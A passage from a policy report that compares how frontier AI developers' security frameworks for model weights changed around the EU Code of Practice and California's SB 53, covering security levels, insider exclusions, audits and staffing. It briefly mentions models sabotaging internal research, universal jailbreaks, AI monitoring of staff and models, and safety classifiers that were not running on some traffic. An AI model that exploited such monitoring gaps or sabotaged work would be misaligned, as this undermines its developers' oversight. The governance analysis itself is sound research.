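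The section still clearly discloses more than OpenAI's earlier statements did. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) mentioned investments in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" for its research infrastructure, including unreleased weights, and said that it had described the security of its supercomputers in general terms. Wang and colleagues found no published evidence of an insider threat programme at OpenAI at the end of 2024, but by May 2026 the company had published a description of one. OpenAI says that it wrote the document to explain how it meets its legal obligations, so it is fair to credit the law with much of the disclosure. The February 2025 statement suggests that the safeguards themselves may well be older.

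xAI's framework is the easiest to compare over time, because the company revised the same document twice within a year. In August 2025, xAI (2025) called it a Risk Management Framework and mentioned no law in the opening. On 30 December, two days before SB 53 took effect, xAI (2025) renamed it the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, close to the statute's own term, and added a sentence stating that it complies with the Californian law. Little else changed. Zhu counted nine material changes, of which five were additions and one was a weakening.

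In the December passage on information security, xAI claimed that its standards were sufficient to keep critical model information from "being stolen by a motivated non-state actor". The practices it listed were encrypting the weights, restricting access by role, and monitoring in real time for unauthorised transfers.

The security section of the next version, dated 30 June 2026, omits that claim. xAI (2026) instead promises to maintain "a documented Security Goal", which is the Code's term. The goal will identify the attackers that xAI's measures are designed to protect against, including sophisticated non-state actors, insiders and state-sponsored actors, and xAI will review it at least once a year. The list of practices that protect the weights is the same as in December. xAI adds that it based its standards on a publication of NIST, the American standards agency, and that it undergoes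 SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which outside auditors test over several months whether a company's controls work.

| Subject | OpenAI, May 2026 | xAI, December 2025 | xAI, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers named | None | Motivated non-state actors | Sophisticated non-state actors, insiders, state-sponsored actors and others |
| Encryption of weights | In storage and in transit | Yes, without detail | Yes, without detail |
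| Access | Several people must approve; detailed logs; limited rate | By role | By role |
| Insiders | Screening, training, monitoring, sandboxes | Nothing specific | Named as attackers; few specific measures |
| Outside checks on security | Audits, certification, external assessments | None mentioned | SOC 2 Type II evaluations |

xAI's June text is not clearly stronger or weaker than the December one. It covers more attackers, including state-sponsored ones, whom the Code does not always require a signatory to name. But in June xAI only stated a goal for its defences, whereas in December it claimed they were good enough. SB 53 penalises materially false statements, which gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer the June wording. xAI published no explanation of the revision, so its actual reason is unknown.

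A public passage with little detail can be compatible with the Code. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that marks which text derives from the Code, from SB 53 or from neither. It quotes the Code as requiring a "high-level description" of a signatory's processes and measures. The AI Office gets a fuller account, so the absence of a device register from a public document isn't evidence that the company lacks one.

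### Anthropic's audits and its promise to delete weights

In May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's voluntary policy contained a passage on auditing the company's security programme. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, no longer had it. Zhu classed the commitment as relocated, because a passage on the same subject stands in the compliance framework. The two differ in how much they specify:

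| Voluntary policy, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Compliance framework, version 2 (July 2026) |
|---|---|
| Independent validation of threat modelling and risk assessments | Risk assessments by third parties |
| An audit, by sampling, of whether the controls work in operation | Regular tests and independent reviews of the controls |
| Periodic, broad and independent tests by well-known expert red-teamers | Penetration testing, with no word on who does it |
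| Findings shared with management at suitable intervals | Insights used to strengthen security |
| No counterpart in the passage | Programmes for reporting vulnerabilities; rehearsals of incident response |

The later text is looser. Under the earlier text, an auditor could have checked whether Anthropic had hired the kind of red-teamers it described or had sampled its controls. The later text refers to testing controls regularly, which almost any serious security department could claim to do. When Anthropic announced version 3.0, it did not connect the audit commitments to the compliance framework, so Zhu counted the change as silent.

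The earlier wording was less firm than the list suggests, however. Anthropic had undertaken to "develop plans" for audits and wrote that it expected them to include these elements. On Zhu's own scale, an expectation is less binding than a statement of current practice, such as the later passage. The later passage also covers independent review without the Code's condition that a company's internal expertise be inadequate. It is vaguer than the earlier promise, which no law enforced. But it is in the document Anthropic wrote to comply with SB 53, so California's Attorney General could sue if it turned out to be untrue.

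It is also uncertain whether the commitment moved. The compliance framework was two months old when version 3.0 came out, so it may already have contained a similar passage alongside the audit commitments. The withdrawn versions would show whether it did. The change also does not prove that Anthropic audits its security less than before.

The same revision, version 3.0, removed Anthropic's promise to delete a model's weights as a last resort if it could not secure them to the required standard. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had also promised to pause the training of a comparably capable model until its ASL-3 security standard was in place. It now promises to delay development as needed only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparably capable model.

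Anthropic explained at length that it wanted commitments that were difficult but achievable for one company, and that other risks needed action by the whole industry. Zhu counted both changes as announced. The change to weight deletion was first coded as "partially announced", because Anthropic had described the removal of its hardest commitments as a group without mentioning this one. The quoted explanation does not refer to any legal duty. Neither law required Anthropic to promise deletion or prevented it from withdrawing the promise.

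That is in tension with Anthropic's own case for the law. When it published the compliance framework, Anthropic argued that SB 53 would ensure that transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Less than ten weeks afterwards, it dropped or loosened 56 commitments in its voluntary policy. It did so publicly, with an account of more than 14,000 words, but on the strict reading 58 of the revision's 86 material changes were silent. SB 53's duties apply only to the framework a developer publishes under the statute. Anthropic had named the compliance framework as that document, but the promise to delete weights was in the voluntary policy.

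### Microsoft's yearly review

Microsoft also changed one of its commitments to match the law. In its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), Microsoft committed to discussing every six months how the framework might need improving. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) changed this to at least every twelve months, and the changelog attributes the change to "regulatory obligations".

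Microsoft changed its promise to review its framework every six months to once a year, the minimum in both laws. Neither law required this change, because reviews every six months already met the minimum. Microsoft described it as "adjusting the update cadence", without saying whether reviews would become more or less frequent. Zhu counted the change as partially announced.

One yearly review by Microsoft could take more work than two informal ones, because the yearly assessment under the Code is formal and a signatory must send the AI Office each update of its framework within five business days. But Microsoft described the commitment in the same words in both versions, as "an explicit discussion" of possible improvements. SB 53 also meant that missing a six-monthly discussion could bring a civil penalty instead of just some embarrassment, if the promise was in the company's framework under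 the statute.

The effect on weights is indirect, since security is one part of the framework that the review covers. The case is valuable mainly as evidence of cause, because this reduction is the only change Zhu quotes that the company itself attributed to regulation.

The rest of Microsoft's revision is more mixed. The heading for security measures in the contents list is unchanged. Microsoft added thresholds for loss of control over a model and harmful manipulation of people, both of which the Code names as systemic risks. Zhu counted 21 material changes and found 86 per cent of them silent on the strict reading, the highest rate among the eight revisions with an account. Microsoft's changelog had six entries and 291 words.

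### Meta and Google DeepMind

| Revision | Date of the later version | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| xAI, August to December 2025 | December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Microsoft, version 1 to 2026 | February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
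| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |

These are Zhu's counts of all material changes in revisions since August 2025. Meta stands out for how much it added, which fits the expectation that a law would change most at companies that had published least. Because Meta refused to sign the Code, SB 53 is the more likely of the two laws to have prompted its additions. But Zhu's totals do not show how many of the additions concern security, and a company that starts keeping more of its weights private has reasons other than the law to write about protecting them.

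One of the changes that weakened Meta's framework does relate to weights. Under the earlier version, Meta would not release a model that reached its "high" risk threshold. Under the new version, as Meta notes in its changelog, it may deploy such a model if it has strong evidence that its safeguards withstand deliberate attack and reduce the risk to moderate or lower. This condition would be harder to meet for a model with public weights than for one Meta keeps on its own servers, because any user can train away the public model's refusals.

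Google DeepMind revised its framework twice after the European duties began. Version 3.0, of September 2025, mostly loosened existing commitments, and version 3.1, of April 2026, mostly tightened them. Version 3.1 also has the lowest strict silent rate in the study, at 48 per cent, but all six of its weakenings were silent, compared with two of its ten strengthenings.

Version 3.0 of DeepMind's framework shows how a security commitment can weaken without any change to the security text. DeepMind had defined one of its dangerous-capability thresholds as a substantial acceleration of AI progress, for example a doubling, compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024. It replaced this with acceleration compared with "historical rates" and announced that it had sharpened its definitions. In these frameworks, a threshold typically determines when stronger safeguards are required, including those for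 weights. If outsiders cannot tell whether a model has crossed the threshold, they cannot tell whether the stronger safeguards are required.

### Whether the laws added, moved or lowered commitments

The clearest additions follow the wording of the Code. Harmful manipulation is a good example, because the Code requires signatories to assess it and companies had paid it little attention in their voluntary documents. Anthropic added risk tiers for it to its compliance framework in March 2026, and Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI cover it in their 2026 documents. By July 2026, Anthropic described the thresholds in its voluntary policy as covering chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research, with manipulation and cyber attacks left to the compliance framework.

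For weight security, the equivalent sign of the Code's influence is xAI's Security Goal, a concept the Code introduced and xAI adopted by name. OpenAI's section on insiders also follows the Code's subjects but omits its numbers. Without the Code, these additions to the text would probably have been different or shorter. None of the quoted passages commits a company to a measure as exact as those in Appendix 4. Some developers use named security levels instead of such measures, which is a separate matter.

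When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. A company that supports a bill has a reason to present it as modest, but the published documents partly support Anthropic's claim. xAI has not changed the list of measures it published in December 2025, and OpenAI had referred to its protection of weights and its insider safeguards before either law applied.

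The separation into two documents may be the more lasting effect. A voluntary framework used to tell the public what the company aimed for, and it was also the only text that outsiders could hold the company to. A developer with a compliance framework can write that document cautiously and treat the voluntary one as a statement of its current thinking. This could lead companies to promise more in the voluntary document, since doing so carries less legal risk. OpenAI describes its Preparedness Framework as the place for practices that go beyond the law. But the voluntary document also becomes easier to cut back, as Anthropic's version 3.0 suggests, because the legal minimum remains in place elsewhere.

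The text alone cannot show whether Anthropic would have cut its policy as deeply without the compliance framework. Anthropic already thought it could not keep some of the policy's commitments on its own, and other developers had loosened their policies before any law applied. OpenAI made 32 material changes to its existing commitments in April 2025, and 30 of them weakened those commitments.

### What the text can show about practice

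A company can rewrite its framework without changing its security, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scores have the same limit. Text written for the laws is also weaker evidence because companies can copy it from one another. xAI's June 2026 framework contains two consecutive sentences on accepting residual risk that are identical to two in the framework OpenAI had published a month earlier. The two frameworks' introductions to security also have a similar structure, and both include the phrase "access is tightly managed". xAI may have borrowed from OpenAI, or both may have worked from a common source.

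Both statements may be true, but their shared wording makes a new sentence in a framework weak evidence of a new practice. Specific sentences, such as Anthropic's list of measures from May 2025, are the most likely to reflect a company's own work, and most of them came before the laws.

Developers can now be penalized in California for materially false statements, so OpenAI's statement that several people must approve access to weights deserves somewhat more trust than it would have in 2024. Stelling and colleagues caution that it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation.

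OpenAI refers to SOC 2 audits and to certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and xAI refers to SOC 2 evaluations. Independent auditors carry these out, so they are better evidence of practice than a company's own description. But they cover information security in general, and a company can have both a SOC 2 audit and ISO 27001 certification without meeting the specific requirements of Appendix 4. OpenAI does make the link to model weights that Wang and colleagues looked for, since it describes the certified programme as protecting weights along with training and customer data. Neither company's framework states what the auditors tested or against which attackers.

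## Security levels that developers name

A security promise is easiest to check when the developer names a security level, because each level is defined by the attackers that the defences should stop. Developers that name a level usually require it for models with a particular dangerous capability. Stelling and colleagues argue that developers should also show why the level is enough to keep the remaining risk tolerable. If the laws raised standards, companies should have named higher levels after August 2025, or reached levels before their models' capabilities required them.

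| Developer | Level or attacker named before August 2025 | Trigger | Claim to have reached it | Known change since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ASL-3: most attackers, with listed exceptions | Significant help for people with basic technical training to make or use weapons of mass destruction | Yes, May 2025 | ASL-3 kept as a floor; promise of higher levels withdrawn |
| Google DeepMind | RAND's SL2, SL3 and SL4, as recommendations | Help with weapons or cyberattacks (SL2); much faster AI progress (SL3); fully automated AI research (SL4) | None in the framework | Trigger for SL3 reworded |
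| OpenAI | "High" and "Critical" controls, with no RAND level | Making existing routes to severe harm easier (High); opening new ones (Critical) | High safeguards applied, July 2025 | Separate compliance framework names no attacker |
| Microsoft | Most cybercrime groups and insiders, for "high" models | The model's risk rating | None in the framework | Thresholds added for two more risks |
| Meta | None; access limited to small teams | The model's risk rating | None in the framework | May deploy "high" models if safeguards are strong |
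| Amazon | None | Dangerous capabilities | None in the framework | No second version |
| xAI | Motivated non-state actors, as an intention | None; applies to its models generally | Yes, by December 2025 | Claim replaced by a Security Goal that names state-sponsored actors |
| Mistral AI | No published framework | None | None | Must write a Security Goal as a signatory of the Code |

Only DeepMind uses RAND's scale directly. The other companies' promises can be compared with it only by looking at which attackers they include.

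### What ASL-3 covers

Anthropic calls its levels AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The ASL-2 security standard describes a system that can probably stop most opportunistic attackers, which is close to RAND's SL2. The ASL-3 standard requires the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reproduces the standard in full, including the types of attackers it does not cover.

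| Attacker | Place on RAND's scale | ASL-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Organised cybercrime groups | SL3 | Covered |
| Employees with no access to systems that process weights | SL3, as insiders | Covered |
| Employees who have such access or can request it | SL3, as insiders | Excluded |
| State-sponsored programmes that attack widely with known techniques | No exact counterpart | Covered |
| State-sponsored programmes that target Anthropic | SL4 and SL5 | Excluded |
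| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources | No exact counterpart | Excluded |

Against outsiders, Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is roughly as demanding as SL3, and it also covers terrorists, corporate spies and some state-sponsored attacks. It is weaker against insiders because it excludes the employees best placed to steal weights. An engineer who can ask for an hour's access to a system that processes the weights counts as a "sophisticated" insider and falls outside the standard. Anthropic still has controls that apply to this engineer, but it can claim ASL-3 without showing that they would work.

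The standard treats a cloud company's staff separately from Anthropic's own. If a model runs in a partner's data centre, Anthropic must document how it meets the criteria there. Anthropic says its partners must have equivalent controls, including protection against insider threats.

### A narrower scope, eight days before first use

Anthropic excluded most of these insiders on 14 May 2025, when version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. The policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had recruited them. Anthropic (2026) describes this on its policy page as a minor revision that amended a footnote. Eight days after version 2.2 took effect, the company released Claude Opus 4 and applied ASL-3 for the first time.

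Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records the reasons for the change in its changelog. The biological and chemical threats behind ASL-3 involve large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably defeats those safeguards, than through theft. It added that the employees able to steal a model were too few to have much effect on the overall risk. For models that automate AI research, the main concern was that the model itself would sabotage work inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

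The argument about biological weapons is weaker than it looks. An insider who stole the weights could publish them, giving large numbers of people the unguarded model. Anthropic could patch a jailbreak, but it could not withdraw the published model. Few employees have access, which makes theft less likely but doesn't reduce the harm if one of them succeeds.

The argument about automated research is stronger for the early stage that ASL-3 addressed. Anthropic's 2026 policy does treat theft by states as a danger at a later stage, in which models could replace the company's entire research staff.

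The timing suggests that Anthropic may have narrowed the standard so that it could meet it by the launch. Its stated reasons do not mention readiness, and the public record cannot settle the question. The change is easier to interpret as evidence about the law. Two months earlier, the third draft of the EU Code had proposed SL3 as a minimum and expressly included insiders. A company preparing to meet that draft would have had a reason to keep or expand its coverage of insiders, but Anthropic reduced that coverage.

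### The controls of May 2025

Anthropic's report on the first use of ASL-3 refers to more than 100 new controls and describes four in some detail:

- **Limits on outgoing data.** Anthropic capped how fast data could leave the computing environments that hold its weights, a measure that the Code later listed too. The company called these controls preliminary and expected to make the caps low enough to expose a thief only "over time".
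- **Two-party control.** An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically.
- **Approved software only.** Staff devices block programs that are not on an approved list.
- **Reviewed code changes.** Some changes to sensitive code need additional reviews, and developers must sign their changes cryptographically. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine changes.

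The ASL-3 plan that Anthropic published in October 2024 already included two of these controls: approval by several people for access to weights, and a block on unapproved software. It also included decoys, such as fake model weights, to reveal intruders. It did not list a limit on outgoing data, which Anthropic later described as its more unusual and experimental control.

The plan referred to the law only once, in a passage on a new council of executives. The council would periodically review whether the security programme met the company's obligations, which included contracts, industry practices, and "regulations and statutes". Anthropic therefore counted legal duties among its obligations well before Article 55 applied, but only as one of several.

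Anthropic said it used ASL-3 because of its models' capabilities. Claude Sonnet 3.7, the previous model, had improved on tests related to biological weapons but remained well below the threshold. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, so it applied the standard as a precaution. The company also wanted to practise with the controls before it had to rely on them, and it reserved the right to return to ASL-2 if further tests showed that the model was safe enough.

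Anthropic wrote that its first implementation would almost certainly be imperfect, and its remaining tasks included reducing "exceptions and bypasses to our controls". Some controls therefore did not yet apply everywhere when the company declared the standard in force. Its announcement of the safeguards also listed better protection against sophisticated insiders as future work, although Anthropic had just removed such insiders from the standard's scope.

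### Anthropic's 2026 policy and roadmap

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026. The company still uses ASLs to describe its current protections, but it no longer defines future levels by lists of controls, which it had found too rigid. It now separates what it will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. These are the security parts of version 3.4, from July 2026:

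| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new ones | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for more uses | Security roughly in line with SL4 |
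| Automating or dramatically accelerating AI research | Research projects on extreme security; close monitoring of internal AI development | Security roughly in line with SL4, and controls on insiders with the highest access |

For the lowest capability, Anthropic plans stronger security than it recommends, because ASL-3 covers organised criminals as well as opportunists. For the other two capabilities, it recommends SL4, which means stopping ordinary operations by leading state cyber agencies, but does not promise to reach it. ASL-3 does not cover any state programme that targets the company. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, counts ASL-3 among the protections Anthropic will maintain whatever its competitors do.

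Even the SL4 recommendation is conditional. Anthropic would base the requirement on the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible, industry-wide safety regime. Companies or states that joined such a regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights.

This change reduced what Anthropic had promised. Version 2.1, from March 2025, had identified capabilities that would require safeguards beyond ASL-3, and the policy then barred the company from training or deploying models with those capabilities without adequate protection. Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which the world could become less safe if it paused while less careful developers continued. The change did not lower the security level that Anthropic said it was already applying.

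The same policy requires Anthropic to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as ambitious but not binding. In the October 2026 version, Anthropic (2026) aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. The list is partly secret, which makes the goal hard for outsiders to check. It now includes the physical security of data centres and the security of the underlying computing platform, because Anthropic is building more of its own data centres.

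Another goal is to keep central records of all critical AI development by January 2027 and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. If this works, it would guard against some of the insiders that ASL-3 excludes.

The most ambitious projects aim to protect against attackers that ASL-3 does not cover. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that the company planned a small prototype of its research environment on isolated networks. The company moved the deadline for the first phase from May to September 2026 to free staff for more ordinary improvements. In May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future", but it had not focused on the physical security included in the original goal.

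Anthropic also built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights, which would help detect whether someone has altered the weights.

In February 2026, Anthropic considered but did not select two ideas relevant to the EU Code. One was a study of whether it could use confidential computing, which relies on trusted execution environments, throughout model development. The other was a trial of continuous vetting for staff in high-risk roles, going beyond the Code's background checks and periodic integrity tests. Six months after the EU duty began, Anthropic still regarded the fullest versions of these measures as experimental. This does not mean that it was in breach, because the Code requires less than either project.

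Anthropic also warns that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". This is reasonable for any security program, but it limits what ASL-3 can promise. Anthropic commits to keeping its measures at least as rigorous as they are now, and only hopes that they will keep most attackers out.

### How other developers use levels

Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 was the clearest application of RAND's scale. The company recommended SL2 for a model that could substantially help a poorly resourced person cause mass casualties, reasoning that such a person would probably be unable to steal the weights. In the same half-year, Anthropic chose a standard close to SL3 for a similar danger. Neither law would have required the two companies to set the same level.

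DeepMind recommended SL3 for a model that substantially accelerated AI progress, and SL4 for one that could fully automate AI research. It addressed these recommendations to the whole field and wrote that whether it followed them itself might depend on whether other developers did. DeepMind loosened the threshold for SL3 in September 2025, which made it harder to tell when SL3 was due, although the level did not change.

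OpenAI bases its security requirements on a model's capability rather than on which attackers the security should stop. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model with High capability needs security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard. For a model with Critical capability, the company promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The framework describes types of control, such as access management and monitoring, but does not place the High or Critical standard on RAND's scale. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the High standard is meant to resist criminal groups, insiders or states.

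In its 2025 framework, Microsoft promised to protect models it rated "high" risk against most cybercrime groups and insiders. This is close to SL3 and, on paper, lacks Anthropic's exception for insiders with access. For "critical" models, Microsoft promised its strongest safeguards but acknowledged that security practice needed to mature before it could protect them. Microsoft added two thresholds in 2026, so more kinds of capability can now lead to a high rating.

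Meta and Amazon named no security level. In its 2025 framework, Meta limited access to models with high or critical ratings to small groups of staff and promised protection against hacking and theft, but did not say by whom. Amazon described the security of its cloud infrastructure but not the attackers it should withstand. Zhu found no second labelled version of Amazon's framework. Amazon signed the EU Code, so any effect of the law on its chosen level would be in the documents it gives the AI Office.

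xAI is the only one of these companies to have moved from an intention to a claim and then away from it. In a draft of February 2025, it said that it intended to prevent theft by motivated non-state actors. Its December claim to be able to do so would be roughly SL3 against outsiders, with nothing specific about insiders. The Security Goal that replaced the claim in June 2026 would correspond to SL4 or higher only if xAI meant to withstand states that target it, and xAI did not say that.

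Mistral AI had no published framework when the EU duty began, so it had no stated security level to change. As a signatory to the Code, it has to write a Security Goal for the AI Office. If that is Mistral's first statement of which attackers it plans for, the Code will have changed more at Mistral than at any company in the table, though the public may not see the change.

### The dates beside the laws

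| Date | Move | Direction | Legal date nearby | Company's capability announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic excludes more insiders from ASL-3 | Down | 80 days before Article 55 applied | Claude Opus 4, eight days later |
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic first applies ASL-3 | Up | 72 days before Article 55 applied | Could not rule out that Opus 4 needed it |
| July 2025 | OpenAI first applies High safeguards for biology | Up | Weeks before Article 55 applied | Treated ChatGPT agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, as High |
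| September 2025 | DeepMind rewords its trigger for SL3 | Down | The month after Article 55 applied | None linked to the change |
| February 2026 | Anthropic withdraws its promise of levels above ASL-3 | Down | Eight weeks after SB 53 took effect | Said it was getting harder to rule out a threshold for automated research |
| June 2026 | xAI replaces its claim with a Security Goal | Mixed | 33 days before EU fines became possible | None linked to the change |
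| October 2026 | Anthropic adds data centre security to its goals | Up, as a goal | 11 weeks after EU fines became possible | None; linked to its own data centres |

The two clearest increases in applied protection came before either law took effect, and both companies linked them to their models' capabilities. The companies had known the date of the EU duty for about a year, so they could have acted partly in anticipation of it. But the simpler explanation is that the models' capabilities triggered the increases, because Anthropic was narrowing its treatment of insiders at the same time and OpenAI's framework required High safeguards regardless of the law.

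Anthropic's February 2026 change also followed a capability announcement. Two weeks earlier, the company had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that this judgement depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. As its models approached the capabilities that would have required more than ASL-3, Anthropic stopped promising to reach higher security levels unilaterally. Neither SB 53 nor the Code prevented this, because neither sets a minimum security level.

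xAI's Security Goal is the best candidate for an effect of the law, because it uses the Code's term and appeared shortly before the Commission could impose fines. But it is only weak evidence of a higher level. The other increase after August 2025, Anthropic's data centre goal, has an ordinary business explanation.

The duties may also have kept developers from weakening the protections they actually applied, which these dates would not show.

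### What outsiders have confirmed

No outsider has publicly confirmed that a developer meets ASL-3, SL3 or any comparable level. The most detailed evidence is for Anthropic. Third-party auditors reviewed the initial design of its ASL-3 controls and suggested improvements, but a design review does not test whether the controls work in practice. Anthropic did not name the auditors or publish their findings.

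An outside partner checked Anthropic's analysis of how attackers might reach the weights. The company also hires penetration testers to attack its systems and look for weaknesses. Because the security level is defined by the attackers it should stop, the results of these tests come closest to what an outsider would need to know. But Anthropic has not published which attackers the testers imitated, how much time they had, or whether any of them reached the weights.

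The company also holds several security certifications, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, which have the same limits as the audits that OpenAI and xAI cite.

Anthropic's newer arrangements for outside review do not fill the gap either. About once a year, a third party will check whether the company followed the main procedures in its policy, but not whether the results were adequate. Anthropic also now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, but outside review is compulsory only if a report covers models that cross the threshold for automated research and omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can also request a review. It had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to the newsletter commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026).

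Reviewers must have expertise in testing models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour. A team chosen for that expertise may not know how to test whether someone could break into a data centre or recruit an employee. Anthropic can divide the work among several reviewers, so it could add a security specialist, but its policy does not require one.

Outside confirmation matters because a company can be wrong about its own safeguards. ASL-3 also includes deployment safeguards, which are meant to stop people misusing a model through Anthropic's products. They rely on classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. In the August 2026 report, Anthropic disclosed that the classifiers had not run on some contractors' traffic from May 2025 until April 2026. The Next Web reported the scale in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).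 The failure did not involve stolen weights, but it began the month Anthropic announced that ASL-3 was in force, and outsiders learned of it 15 months later from the company itself.

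## Hiring, spending and announced security measures

Hiring specialists, reassigning engineers and rebuilding systems cost money and delay other work, so these steps are better evidence of a company's priorities than new text in a framework. Most public information about them comes from the companies themselves or from unnamed staff, who usually also gave a reason for the steps.

### Hiring

OpenAI strengthened its security leadership well before either law applied. In October 2024 it hired Dane Stuckey, former head of information security at the software company Palantir, to share that post at OpenAI with Matt Knight, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI brings on security executive Dane Stuckey from Palantir*. Stuckey wrote that OpenAI had to meet high standards of security and compliance to develop safe AI. His mention of compliance is weak evidence that he had the AI Act in mind. The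 EU had adopted the Act earlier that year, but security chiefs also have to comply with customer contracts and certification rules.

In December 2025, the month before SB 53 took effect, OpenAI advertised for a "head of preparedness" with base pay of up to $555,000. By early February it had hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic (Tang, 2026, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would be working with "extremely powerful models soon". The job covers safe development and deployment in general, which is much broader than protecting weights. OpenAI has had a Preparedness Framework since 2023, so it had a reason to hire for the job even without SB 53.

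Anthropic's hiring is also hard to connect to the law. In *Come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, a 2025 recruitment post, staff explained both the hiring and the company's ASL-3 protections by warning that more capable and autonomous AI systems could let bad actors cause very significant harm. They wanted machine learning specialists to prevent dangerous uses of the models, which is a different job from guarding the weights.

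In August 2026 Anthropic appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as its first chief global affairs officer. He had co-led a 2025 study that informed SB 53, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*. His new job includes managing relations with governments, so his appointment may have no bearing on weight security despite its clear link to the law.

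Counting vacancies raises the same problem. The OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, reports that Anthropic was seeking 32 safety and security specialists in July 2026 to prevent people from using its models for purposes such as nuclear weapons development, cybercrime and fraud. Counting all 32 as security staff could group weapons experts with engineers who protect data centres.

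To help isolate the law's effect, a count of job adverts would have to separate jobs in weight protection, insider risk and legal compliance. It would also have to start well before August 2025 and compare these jobs with all of a company's vacancies, since a fast-growing company advertises more jobs of all kinds. Even then, it would only measure planned hiring. One advert can lead to several hires or none, and a company that promotes or transfers its own staff may not advertise at all.

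The wording of a job advert could be more useful than the number of adverts. If a company advertised for someone to prepare its Security Goal for the AI Office, the law would clearly have created at least part of that job. But the new employee might only write documents, which would not make the weights harder to steal.

### Engineers moved to security work

Counting job adverts would miss the largest staffing changes of 2026, because the companies moved people they already employed. Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers also moved temporarily from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done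 so by early summer.

The publication date is misleading because the drive began in early April. That was eight months after Article 55 began to apply, three months after SB 53 took effect and four months before the Commission could impose fines. Anthropic said its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It believed its new model, Mythos, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Its use of AI agents had outgrown its methods of controlling access, and it was adding infrastructure quickly.

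Anthropic did not say how many of the 150 worked on security rather than reliability or privacy, or how many dealt with weights. It also did not give its total number of product engineers, so outsiders cannot tell how large a sacrifice the move was.

In August 2026, OpenAI similarly reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to improve its security infrastructure, according to one unnamed source in a Reuters report published by The Indian Express, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees product development, made the reassignment. It may overlap with an internal "code red" that OpenAI described in *The defender's window is closing*. The code red involved more than 250 people, covered over 100 service areas, and took priority over everything except critical business operations.

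In that sprint, OpenAI used its own models to search for software flaws, check whether attackers could exploit them and write the fixes. Teams closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day, which means at least that many had been open. OpenAI said it ran the sprint because attackers could now use freely downloadable models to run long cyber operations. It did not say how many of the flaws could have exposed weights.

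On 2 November, OpenAI announced it was preparing another sprint with Cathedral Systems, an outside security company, after Reuters asked for comment on OpenAI's security record. Days earlier, Cathedral had said it had broken into Anthropic's systems and reached internal Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included some business contacts and basic user account records.

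The extra security also uses computing power and slows research. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring its models used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored work. It also reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", including a two-week pause in some training. None of these figures is a security budget, and without comparable spending figures from before August 2025, they cannot show whether either law increased spending.

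### Limits on access and outgoing traffic

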